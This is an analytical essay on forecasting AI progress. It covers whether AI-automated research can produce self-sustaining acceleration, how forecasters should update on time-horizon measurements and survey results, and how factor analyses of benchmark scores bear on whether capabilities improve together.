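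Some evidence also points to a large effect on labour. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon study, argues that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling the pace of progress would require much more than a twofold increase in effective output, or more R&D compute, according to Greenblatt's formula.

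The cause also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Tadepalli's argument makes the second condition harder to judge.

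### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the feedback model, the acceleration can compound without extra inputs only if r is above 1. METR's study doesn't show that r is above 1, because Anthropic also added researchers and computing power during the year. AI could double the pace of research once, and research could still slow down if those inputs stopped growing.

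Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback would need to be, in a paper from September, before METR's study came out. They wrote the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. If both are assumed to triple each year, the return is 1. For progress to sustain itself, each additional ECI point must then increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, a 10% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.6 ECI points, which raises research effort by nearly 10%, enough to support another improvement of about the same size.

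To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, a figure from Anthropic's staff that is probably too high. The gain per point is then 4^(1/16) − 1, or 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

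This puts the feedback below the threshold, but the estimates are uncertain enough that it could be above it. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is the highest estimate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. If research effort quadruples each year instead of tripling, the threshold rises to 19%. The 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the current gain is probably larger. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

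The later staff polls don't settle the question. Doubling productivity from one model to a better one would meet the 15% threshold only if the models were less than about five ECI points apart. Productivity gains also overstate the increase in total research effort, because experiments need computing power as well as labour.

Even if r rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose training has two stages that each need 50 units of computing power, and AI helps researchers improve only the first. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never double, because the second stage still needs 50 units. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the second stage.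 They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and to help less with designing new kinds of model.

Developers could measure much of what is missing from these estimates. For example, they know how much computing power their AI agents use for research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes to it.

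## What accepting moderate progress implies about faster progress

People who expect an explosion in AI capabilities sometimes argue that anyone who accepts steady progress should expect one too. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *Continuous doesn't mean slow* briefly argues that once a lab has AI that can fully replace its employees, it can multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and that if those AIs do AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

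Four separate claims can support an argument like this, and people often run them together:

- Fast progress is also moderate progress, so learning that progress will be at least moderate makes fast progress more likely.
- On a steady trend, each milestone follows the one before it after a predictable interval.
- New models can show that the pace is higher than the forecaster thought.
- Better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better.

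The claim about fast and moderate progress is a theorem of probability, and the claim about milestones follows from the assumed pace by simple arithmetic. How much a new model should change a forecast depends on how noisy the measurements are. Whether AI speeds up research is an empirical question.

### Fast progress is also moderate progress

Suppose a forecaster calls a year's progress moderate if the time horizon doubles at least twice, and fast if it doubles at least three times. Every fast year is then also a moderate one, so:

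P(fast | at least moderate) = P(fast) / P(at least moderate)

Learning that progress will be at least moderate never makes fast progress less likely, because the new probability of fast progress is the old one divided by the probability of at least moderate progress, which is at most 1. How likely fast progress becomes depends on the spread of the forecast. The table shows three forecasters whose forecasts are all normal distributions with a mean of two doublings.

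| Standard deviation (doublings) | P(fast) | P(fast, given at least moderate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 16% | 32% |
| 2 | 31% | 62% |

All three forecasters give moderate progress a 50% chance, so confirming it doubles their probability of fast progress. Only the one with the widest spread should then call fast progress likely. A normal distribution that wide also gives a 16% chance that the longest horizon so far will shrink, which is impossible, so a skewed distribution is more realistic.

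AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. A lognormal distribution with that interval gives a 68% chance of at least two doublings a year and a 37% chance of at least three. Someone who held this view and then learned that there would be at least two doublings a year should raise the chance of at least three to 54%.

The theorem makes little difference to people who already accept moderate progress. If a forecaster gives moderate progress 95% and fast progress 16%, confirming moderate progress raises fast progress only to 17%. A forecaster also cannot put off the increase until the evidence arrives. Someone who gives moderate progress 90%, and would give fast progress 60% once moderate progress was confirmed, must already give fast progress at least 54%. *Predictable updating about AI risk* discusses changes of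 mind that people can see coming and should already have made.

It is easy to confuse the chance that progress will at least keep up with the trend with the chance that it will be faster. For example, a comment on Astral Codex Ten says that if progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, roughly on it or faster, there is a 66% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything people can) in the next five to ten years. That 66% includes both on-trend and faster progress. Faster progress alone has a 33% chance, which rises to 50% if slower progress is ruled out.

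"Moderate" can also mean moderate and no faster, which rules out fast progress for the period in question. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the word this way in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts and skilled forecasters to choose whether slow, moderate or rapid progress best matches the state of AI. If a forecaster gives these probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, ruling out slow progress raises the probability of rapid progress to 36%, while confirming moderate progress lowers it to zero.

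*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The institute had presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, though it later corrected the wording. The two are different, because a forecaster could expect 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" and still be certain that most would not.

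### The interval between milestones

If the time horizon doubles every four months, a forecaster who expects 40-hour tasks by December 2026 should expect 160-hour tasks, which take a person about a month of work, by August 2027. A forecaster who accepts the first date but doesn't expect 160-hour tasks until December 2034 is predicting that each doubling will take four years instead of four months, and needs to explain the slowdown.

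Some forecasters give a reason to expect moderate progress but not faster progress. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, cites the limited room for expanding reinforcement learning. That position is consistent even if the reason turns out to be wrong.

The growth rate is constant in this example. The horizon gains 30 hours in the eight months before December 2026 and 120 hours in the eight months after. Both gains follow the same exponential trend, even if someone calls the larger one "fast progress".

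The forecaster can give the later milestone a lower probability than the earlier one. If they think there is an 80% chance of reaching 40 hours by December, and a 70% chance that the pace then holds or increases, the probability of reaching 160 hours by August is 56%. Each further milestone adds uncertainty about the pace.

Published median dates can make the interval between milestones look too long. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gives median dates for two such milestones. The earlier is the point at which a leading company would be better off losing all its human AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020, and the later is AI that outperforms top human experts. The two dates are about three and a half years apart, but his median time from the earlier milestone to the later one is only about 1.75 years, assuming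 the earlier one arrives before 2035.

This is because each step has some chance of taking very long. Suppose two consecutive steps each have an independent 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median time for each step is one year, but both take one year only 36% of the time, so the median total is eleven years. The median dates for the two milestones are therefore ten years apart, although the median gap between them is one year.

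When the earlier milestone arrives, a forecaster should therefore often expect the later one sooner than the published medians suggest, even if progress hasn't sped up. Greenblatt also thinks that the earlier the first milestone arrives, the shorter the remaining gap is likely to be. Feedback could cause this correlation, but so could a common cause, such as AI being an easier problem than people thought.

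### Learning the pace from new models

Suppose a forecaster expects 1.5 doublings a year and then observes two. The new estimate lies between them:

new estimate = 1.5 + w × (2 − 1.5)

The weight w depends on how uncertain the forecaster was and how noisy the observation is:

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

If the prior (the forecast before the observation) has a standard deviation of 1 doubling and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, then w is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and the estimate rises to 1.9. A more precise measurement would bring the estimate closer to 2, but it can't exceed 2 while w is below 1.

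The observation also makes the forecaster more certain, which can make fast progress less likely. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.45, and the chance that the underlying pace is at least three doublings a year falls from 6.7% to 0.7%. This chance falls because an observed pace close to two a year is evidence against a pace of three. Learning only that progress would be at least moderate would have raised the chance, because it would have ruled out only slower paces.

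This formula assumes normal distributions. With other distributions, the estimate can end up above the observed pace. Suppose a forecaster believes the pace is either 1.5 or 4 doublings a year, starts with 20% on the faster pace, and observes 3 doublings, with the same noise as before. Three is closer to 4 than to 1.5, so the probability of the faster pace rises to 75% and the estimate becomes 3.4. This result depends on the forecaster having had a reason to take the faster pace seriously beforehand.

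Real measurements of single models usually deserve much less weight than 0.8. For example, the rise from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is a pace of nearly six doublings a year. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, and because the rise took only a fifth of a year, converting it to an annual pace multiplies the error by five. That makes the pace almost worthless as evidence. With the same prior, its weight is about 0.04, and the estimate rises from 1.5 to only 1.7 doublings a year. Todd judges the chart similarly in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, putting Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50% success, well within the confidence interval, and on the trend or very close to it at 80%.

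A series of models can justify a larger revision. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra revises her January forecast of the time horizon AI would reach by the end of 2026. Her median had been 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. Extrapolating for a year from five hours gives 16 hours at the pace since 2019, 43 hours at the pace since 2024 and 54 hours at the pace of 2025 alone. She concludes that she should probably have used only the previous year's pace. By September, Astra's reported horizon was about a working week, which had already reached the 40-hour level in her forecast.

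After Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That would require almost no acceleration, because a horizon of 12 hours in early February that doubles every three and a half months reaches about 102 hours at the end of December. Most of the change in the forecast comes from a higher starting point and from using the pace of 2025 instead of the long-run average.

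### When better AI speeds up research

A forecaster who expects progress to be faster than both the earlier estimate and the observed pace usually needs a reason to think it will speed up. The most common reason is that AI will accelerate AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* contrasts this feedback with a world in which the field advances at a constant rate.

Suppose each doubling of the horizon makes research 10% faster. Two doublings then make it 21% faster, and the forecast for the next year rises from 1.9 doublings to 2.3, which is above the observed 2. If each doubling makes research only 2% faster, the forecast is still just below 2. So accepting that there is some feedback implies faster progress only if the feedback is large enough. The evidence on its size, including METR's study of Anthropic, is still too uncertain to show whether the feedback can sustain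 itself.

The next table compares feedback with other explanations for progress that is faster than forecast. In the example, a forecaster expects the horizon to double every four months and reach 40 hours in April 2027, but a model reaches 40 hours in December 2026.

| What the early arrival means | 160 hours | 2,560 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A fluke, after which progress returns to the trend | December 2027 | April 2029 |
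| AI is four months ahead, but the pace is the same | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| The pace is now three months per doubling | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| The next doubling takes three months, and each later one 10% less time | June 2027 | February 2028 |

The last two rows reach 160 hours in the same month, so the next two doublings would barely help to tell a faster constant pace from feedback. If the surprise is real, the success of Farmer and Lafond's random-walk forecasts is a reason to favour the second row over the first, but a surprise caused by measurement error won't carry over to later models.

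There are reasons besides feedback to expect the *time horizon* to grow faster. Developers can increase the inputs to research. The horizon can also grow faster without faster research because, as Cotra points out, long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one failing test, but a month-long project often splits into parts that take days. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate with each other, they may be able to handle much larger projects without a further breakthrough. She doubts this will fully work, because planning how to divide a six-month project might take two months.

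Greenblatt gives a related reason to expect faster progress on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. An AI can write tests, run them, notice its mistakes and keep going, so once it is good enough at recovering from errors, each doubling of its time horizon is easier than the last. In March 2026, he estimated that 50% horizons on such tasks, if they needed few new ideas, were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had expected them to be four times as long.

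The past data alone give little support for acceleration. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* calls it unreasonable to put more than about 5% probability on a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's 50% time horizons. A reply mostly agrees, if automation is left aside. The remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give other arguments for acceleration, such as feedback from automated research.

Greenblatt's forecast combines several of these arguments. In early 2026, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. New models had exceeded his expectations, and he thought developers would use much more training compute that year. He also reasoned that if AI is further along and more useful to researchers than he had thought, progress in 2026 should be faster.

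He warns against counting this last effect twice, since his earlier forecasts already assumed that research speeds up as automation approaches. Suppose a forecast has five stages left, taking 24, 18, 12, 6 and 3 months because AI helps more at each one, for a total of 63 months. If the forecaster learns that AI has already finished the first stage, 39 months remain. The estimates for the later stages already include AI's growing help, so shortening them again for the same reason would be a mistake. Evidence that AI helps researchers more *at a given stage* than the forecaster had assumed would be a good reason to shorten them.

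AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* avoids much of this confusion by stating the feedback explicitly. It lists successive milestones in AI's ability to do AI research. For each gap between them, it estimates how long people alone would need to improve the software, and how much the AI available at each milestone would speed them up. If people would need three years and AI makes the work five times as fast on average, the gap takes a little over seven months. A critic can then dispute either estimate.

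The argument from Planned Obsolescence lacks an estimate of how much 100,000 times as much labour would speed up research. Greenblatt's formula gives a speedup of about 560 times if research computing power stays fixed. But nobody has tested the formula on anything like that increase in labour, and if a tenth of research time went to something more labour couldn't shorten, such as waiting for experiments, the speedup would be limited to ten times.

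Critics focus on these assumptions. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a philosophy paper, argues that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions with too little support. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* grants that extrapolating from conditions inside AI labs naturally leads to an intelligence explosion, but it is about what might prevent one. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* assumes for the sake of argument that AI research is automated, but denies that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman in every field.

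Greenblatt's tests suggest one possible limit on faster progress. His agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large, easily checked software projects. On a hard AI research task that was also easy to check, they made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mainly because they chose ideas poorly. He expects that excellent performance on easily checked software tasks alone would speed up AI research moderately, until something else became the bottleneck. But he adds that very fast engineers with ordinary judgement could still speed up research a lot, and that AI might soon resemble them.

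### The METR and Forecasting Research Institute pilot

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on how much AI's ability to do research would speed up AI progress. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site.

The main question was how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in those six years. To repeat that in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year, which is three times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

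The survey then repeated the question for several scenarios in which AI had reached a given level of research ability by 2027. One scenario defined that level using RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks that take people about a day.

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than people on RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
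| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some far more sceptical than the experts |

The percentages are medians. RE-Bench made little difference to the forecasts, partly because many participants already expected AI to beat it by 2027. One participant also doubted that the benchmark captured novelty and open-ended planning, which seemed important for speeding up research.

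The month-long projects reduced the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of their disagreement about acceleration. But neither group thought success on these projects would make a threefold acceleration likely.

The experts' median hardly moved, which is strange. If acceleration could happen only after AI had met the condition, dividing the unconditional forecast by the conditional one would give the probability of the condition itself. That probability would be 8/18, or 44%, for the superforecasters and 20/20.5, or 98%, for the experts. Few people in 2025 would have been 98% sure of such strong AI by 2027. Some experts may have thought acceleration possible without it, or expected AI to reach that level in 2028. Individual answers may also have moved more than the median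 did, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person.

The deadline may also have kept the answers low. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, and a threefold acceleration would fit six years of progress at the old pace into it. If research sped up only at the start of 2028, the first year would contribute one of those six years, and the second would have to contribute five. A forecaster could therefore expect strong feedback from 2028 and still give a threefold acceleration a low probability.

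The experts gave a much higher probability when the condition was that AI could replace human researchers, not just do better on their projects. That condition is close to the feedback argument because it concerns research itself. Some superforecasters remained unconvinced. Both groups thought post-training methods, which improve a model after its initial training, were the part of effective compute most likely to accelerate. They thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely.

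METR treats the survey's results as only suggestive. Eighteen people took part, some answers to the same question differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently. The experts all had experience forecasting AI, so they weren't typical of AI researchers. The survey is also over a year old. METR's later estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic covers a single company and is below the survey's threefold threshold.

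The groups disagreed much more about what acceleration would do to the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, including disasters as bad as COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their probabilities by similar factors, so the gap remained. If both tripled, for example, 20% would become 60% and 0.3% would become 0.9%.

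The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would imply AGI, which they expected to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it would imply AGI, and they doubted that even AGI would cause such a change. They expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention to prevent it.

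## Whether capabilities improve together

A forecaster who expects rapid progress on software tasks may want to know whether to expect it in mathematics or scientific research too. This is another question about conditional probability, but the two events concern different capabilities, so neither contains the other. No theorem gives a value for P(fast in maths | fast in software), so the forecaster has to estimate it from evidence about how closely the two capabilities move together.

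### Linked technologies

Economists have studied the same question for technology in general. In *Innovation Network* (2016), Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr examined 1.8 million American patents. They used citations from 1975 to 1994 to work out which fields draw on which others, then used recent patenting in those source fields to predict how many patents each field would produce from 1995 onwards. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual numbers, so fields tended to produce more patents when the fields they draw on had recently produced more.

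Pichler, Lafond and Farmer tested forecasts of this kind in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020), using American patents from 1836 to 2017. They compared forecasts based only on a field's own history with forecasts that also used data on the fields it relies on. Adding the linked fields made growth 20% more predictable on average. Even when they supplied the linked fields' actual future growth, which a real forecaster would not know, the gain rose only to 28%.

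Both studies count patents, which measure how much people invent, not how well the technology works. *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2021) estimates yearly improvements in performance. It divides nearly all American patents among 1,757 technologies and estimates each technology's rate from how central its patents are in the citation network. The estimates range from about 2% to more than 200% a year, and over 80% of them are below 25%. Most of these rates are predictions, because few technologies have good performance data.

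Two technologies can both improve for decades at very different rates. In ten years, one that improves by 10% a year becomes 2.6 times as good, and one that doubles every year becomes about 1,000 times as good. On a logarithmic scale both are straight lines, so their correlation over time is exactly 1, even though one has improved hundreds of times as much as the other.

AI capabilities are more closely connected to each other than most patent fields are, because the same model writes code, solves equations and answers history questions. A better training run can improve all of these at once. Researchers have mostly studied the connection by comparing the scores of different models.

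### Principal components and factor analysis

These studies start from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This is the first component. The second captures as much as it can of what remains, and so on. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is:

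share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five tests and a correlation of 0.7, the share is 76%. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 20%.

Factor analysis divides the variation in each test's scores into a part shared with other tests, which the factors explain, and a part specific to that test, which might come from an unusual question format. A general factor is a single underlying variable that accounts for much of the correlation between all the tests. It can be a useful summary even if no single ability causes the scores, just as a price index summarises prices without setting them.

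### From one factor to seven

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people on different cognitive tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, against 40% to 50% in people. The researchers had also expected four narrower factors, for abilities such as reasoning and mathematics, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

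The comparison with people exaggerates how general the models were. Nine of the 12 tests came from sections of a single multiple-choice benchmark, and none tested spatial ability. Many of the tests were also much longer than people could sit through, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar pattern in the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first principal component of the scores captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three captured about 97%. They interpreted the three as general ability, reasoning and programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

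These early studies mostly cover models that predate training in step-by-step reasoning. Later studies disagree about how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) both used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used published scores for major models released since 2019. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a commercial leaderboard from July 2026, which includes tests of paid professional work.

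| Study | Models | Tests | Factors or components | The largest one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% of all variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | 3 | Nearly 80% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | 1 general, 6 narrower | Rises strongly with model size |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of all variance |
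| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% of all variance |

The last two rows count only models with scores on every test. Krakauer began with 39 models and 14 tests, and Zhu with 421 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings.

### Why the counts differ

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu, Krakauer and Kearns all used a method that keeps a factor only if it is stronger than would be expected from random data of the same size. In Zhu's data, this method gives one factor. Another common rule, which keeps a factor if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity, gives four. Zhu also cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60.

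Small samples can make real factors hard to detect. When Krakauer analyzed six tests, only nine models had scores on all of them. The second component was about one and a half times as strong as an average component would be if the tests were unrelated. With so few models, chance alone could produce one nearly twice as strong as that average, so the component didn't count as a factor. It would easily have counted in a sample of thousands.

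The number of factors found also depends on the choice of tests. Kearns found five factors across 19 tests, all from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles, sarcasm and questions about sport. Hardy and colleagues treated that whole benchmark as one of their six tests, so it could have only one factor of its own.

Hardy and colleagues also arrived at their number of factors differently from the others. They used answers to individual questions to compare six possible structures, and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks, which makes seven factors by definition. This structure predicted held-out answers slightly better than a single general factor did. But some of the more flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so the benchmark names are an imperfect guide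 to which abilities belong together.

The six studies agree more than their factor counts suggest. All of them found that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others, and that this tendency doesn't explain all the variation in scores. They disagree about whether the remaining variation is strong and consistent enough to call a separate factor.

Some of the evidence for separate abilities is weaker than it looks. The largest factor Kearns found explained 72% of the shared variance and seemed to stand in for model size. It split into two factors, explaining 41% and 36%, in his statistical model that included size and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and ceilings. Rescaling alone gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so including size didn't cause it.

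Krakauer removed the first component from AI models' scores on five tests and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models trade some abilities off against others. But removing a component that weights five tests almost equally is like scoring each model relative to its own average, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. This makes the average correlation close to −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not there are any trade-offs. The negative average is therefore not evidence of trade-offs, though which pairs are positive could still be informative.

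Hardy and colleagues have more direct evidence that one ability can improve without others. Their general factor rose strongly and consistently with model size. Of the six narrower factors, only the one for a broad knowledge test rose clearly. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the factor specific to following instructions. They tended to do worse on one specific to reasoning about stories and puzzles, though this effect varied a lot from one set of questions to another. If this pattern holds, larger models will improve at most things together, while developers' training choices will determine which abilities improve most.

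### Three kinds of correlation

All six studies mainly measure how scores vary across models. A forecaster could mean any of three things by asking whether two capabilities are correlated:

- Do models that score highly on one also score highly on the other?
- When progress in one speeds up, does progress in the other speed up?
- When one turns out better than forecast, does the other turn out better than forecast too?

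Two capabilities can be correlated in their scores, their growth rates or their forecast errors. Correlations of scores are the easiest to measure because there are hundreds of models. But the other two are directly relevant to forecasting, because growth rates concern how fast capabilities will improve and forecast errors concern what a surprise in one capability implies about another.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Eight models come out at equal intervals, and each takes two tests. On both tests, the trend starts at 30 points and rises five points with each model, and every score is five points above or below it.

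| Model | Test A | Test B | A minus trend | B minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | +5 | +5 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | 45 | 35 | +5 | −5 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | −5 | +5 |
| 5 | 45 | 55 | −5 | +5 |
| 6 | 60 | 50 | +5 | −5 |
| 7 | 55 | 55 | −5 | −5 |
| 8 | 70 | 70 | +5 | +5 |

The scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.84, but their deviations from the trend have a correlation of zero, because the two scores deviate in the same direction for four models and in opposite directions for the other four. The changes from each model to the next are also uncorrelated. A researcher who looked only at the raw scores could easily report a strong general factor, because the first component captures 92% of their variance.

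Suppose a forecaster had predicted the trend correctly, and model 8 then scores five points above it on test A. On this record, the forecaster should still expect the trend value on test B, despite the correlation of 0.84. Model 8 does score above the trend on test B, but model 6, which was also five points above the trend on test A, was five points below it on test B.

Treating a correlation between two rising series as evidence that a surprise in one predicts a surprise in the other is the shared-trend error.

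### Removing the trend

One remedy is to subtract the trend before calculating the correlation. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. Removing the trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. By the formula above, the average correlation fell from about 0.88 to 0.71.

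Zhu made a similar adjustment for date using newer models. The largest factor then accounted for 59.6% of the shared variance, down from 74.5%, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no drop. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation between his 19 tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

A shared trend alone would have left these correlations at about zero, as in the invented example. They stayed higher, so models that are unusually good for their date or size on one test tend to be unusually good on others. Some pairs of tests are much more strongly correlated than average. After Krakauer removed the trend, the correlation was 0.90 between school maths and programming and 0.86 between competition maths and graduate-level science, but only 0.47 between school maths and graduate-level science.

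Even so, a forecaster needs to know whether, when the best available model beats expectations in programming, the best available model will also beat them in science. The remaining correlation doesn't show this, because it can arise when some models are simply better than others released around the same time. Krakauer scaled his general factor so that the weakest of the 19 models scored 0 and the strongest scored 100. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 58, while Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, released four months later, scored 0. GPT-4 was well above the trend on most tests and Llama 2 was well below it, which by itself produces a strong positive correlation.

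To test that, a researcher would have to take the highest score on each test at each date, forecast the next score from earlier data, and compare the errors. A trend fitted to the whole period also uses later scores, so distances from it are not forecast errors.

### Comparing only the best models

The correlation between scores on two tests also depends on how much the models differ. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.84 across all eight models but 0.65 among the last four, which are also the best four. The tests are the same, but the trend covers a smaller range in four models than in eight, so deviations from it account for more of the differences in scores.

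This could explain part of the "fall" of the general factor that Krakauer describes. On the five tests, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among models from April to September 2024. He attributes the change to developers specialising. But the first period was about twice as long as the second, so scores had more time to rise together. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, so the later models were closer to the maximum score and had less room to differ.

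Each period also has only seven models. If two tests have a correlation of 0.71 across seven models, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.95. For a later period, which includes the first reasoning models, Krakauer reports that the first component explains 64% of the variance on four tests, but this figure comes from only four models and he treats it as descriptive. The general factor may have weakened, but this evidence can't establish that it did.

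Small differences at the top can also reflect noise. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by their estimate of general ability, adjusting for who submitted each model and how they trained it. Only one model from the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed there. About 90% stayed in the top tenth.

If programming and science scores have a low correlation among today's best models, the best model for programming may not be the best for science, which matters to a buyer choosing between them. But the low correlation is a poor reason to expect the two capabilities to diverge over the next three years. If both keep improving, the range of scores will widen again and the correlation will rise, even if their deviations from trend are unrelated.

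### What scores across models can predict

Correlations across models help forecasters estimate a model's unknown scores from its known ones. Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks to predict how well it would do on tests of AI agents, after fitting the relationship only to weaker models. The ECI also relies on the idea that a few scores can stand in for many.

Zhu tested this on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work. Release date and other basic facts about the models explained 46% of the variation in their scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis. The average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors calculated from those benchmarks explained 81%. The three factors did slightly better than the average with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The 11 benchmarks included the other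 three of professional or agentic work, so the predictions relied partly on similar benchmarks.

Predicting stronger models' scores from those of weaker ones is harder. For each of his 19 tests, Kearns fitted the relationship to the bottom 80% of scores and used it to predict the top 20%. Using factors from the other tests cut the average squared error by about two-thirds compared with using model size alone, but two tests accounted for about half of the remaining error. A forecaster who assumes a new capability will follow the others may usually be close but occasionally be far off.

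In these tests, the researcher already has the new model's scores on other benchmarks. A forecaster predicting what models will do in 2028 must first predict how fast scores on those benchmarks will rise.

### Correlated growth rates

Capabilities may improve at correlated rates because they share inputs. More training compute improves many capabilities at once, as the nearly straight lines in Ruan and colleagues' data suggest. If compute grew more slowly, progress would probably slow in most areas. But other inputs are specific to one capability. For example, a developer may buy thousands of programming tasks for reinforcement learning and do nothing comparable for law.

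A simple model splits each capability's growth rate into a part shared by both capabilities and a part specific to that capability. If these parts are independent and the two growth rates have equal variance, the correlation between the growth rates is the shared part's fraction of that variance. For example, if over many years the shared part has a variance of 0.4 and each specific part has a variance of 0.6, the correlation is 0.4.

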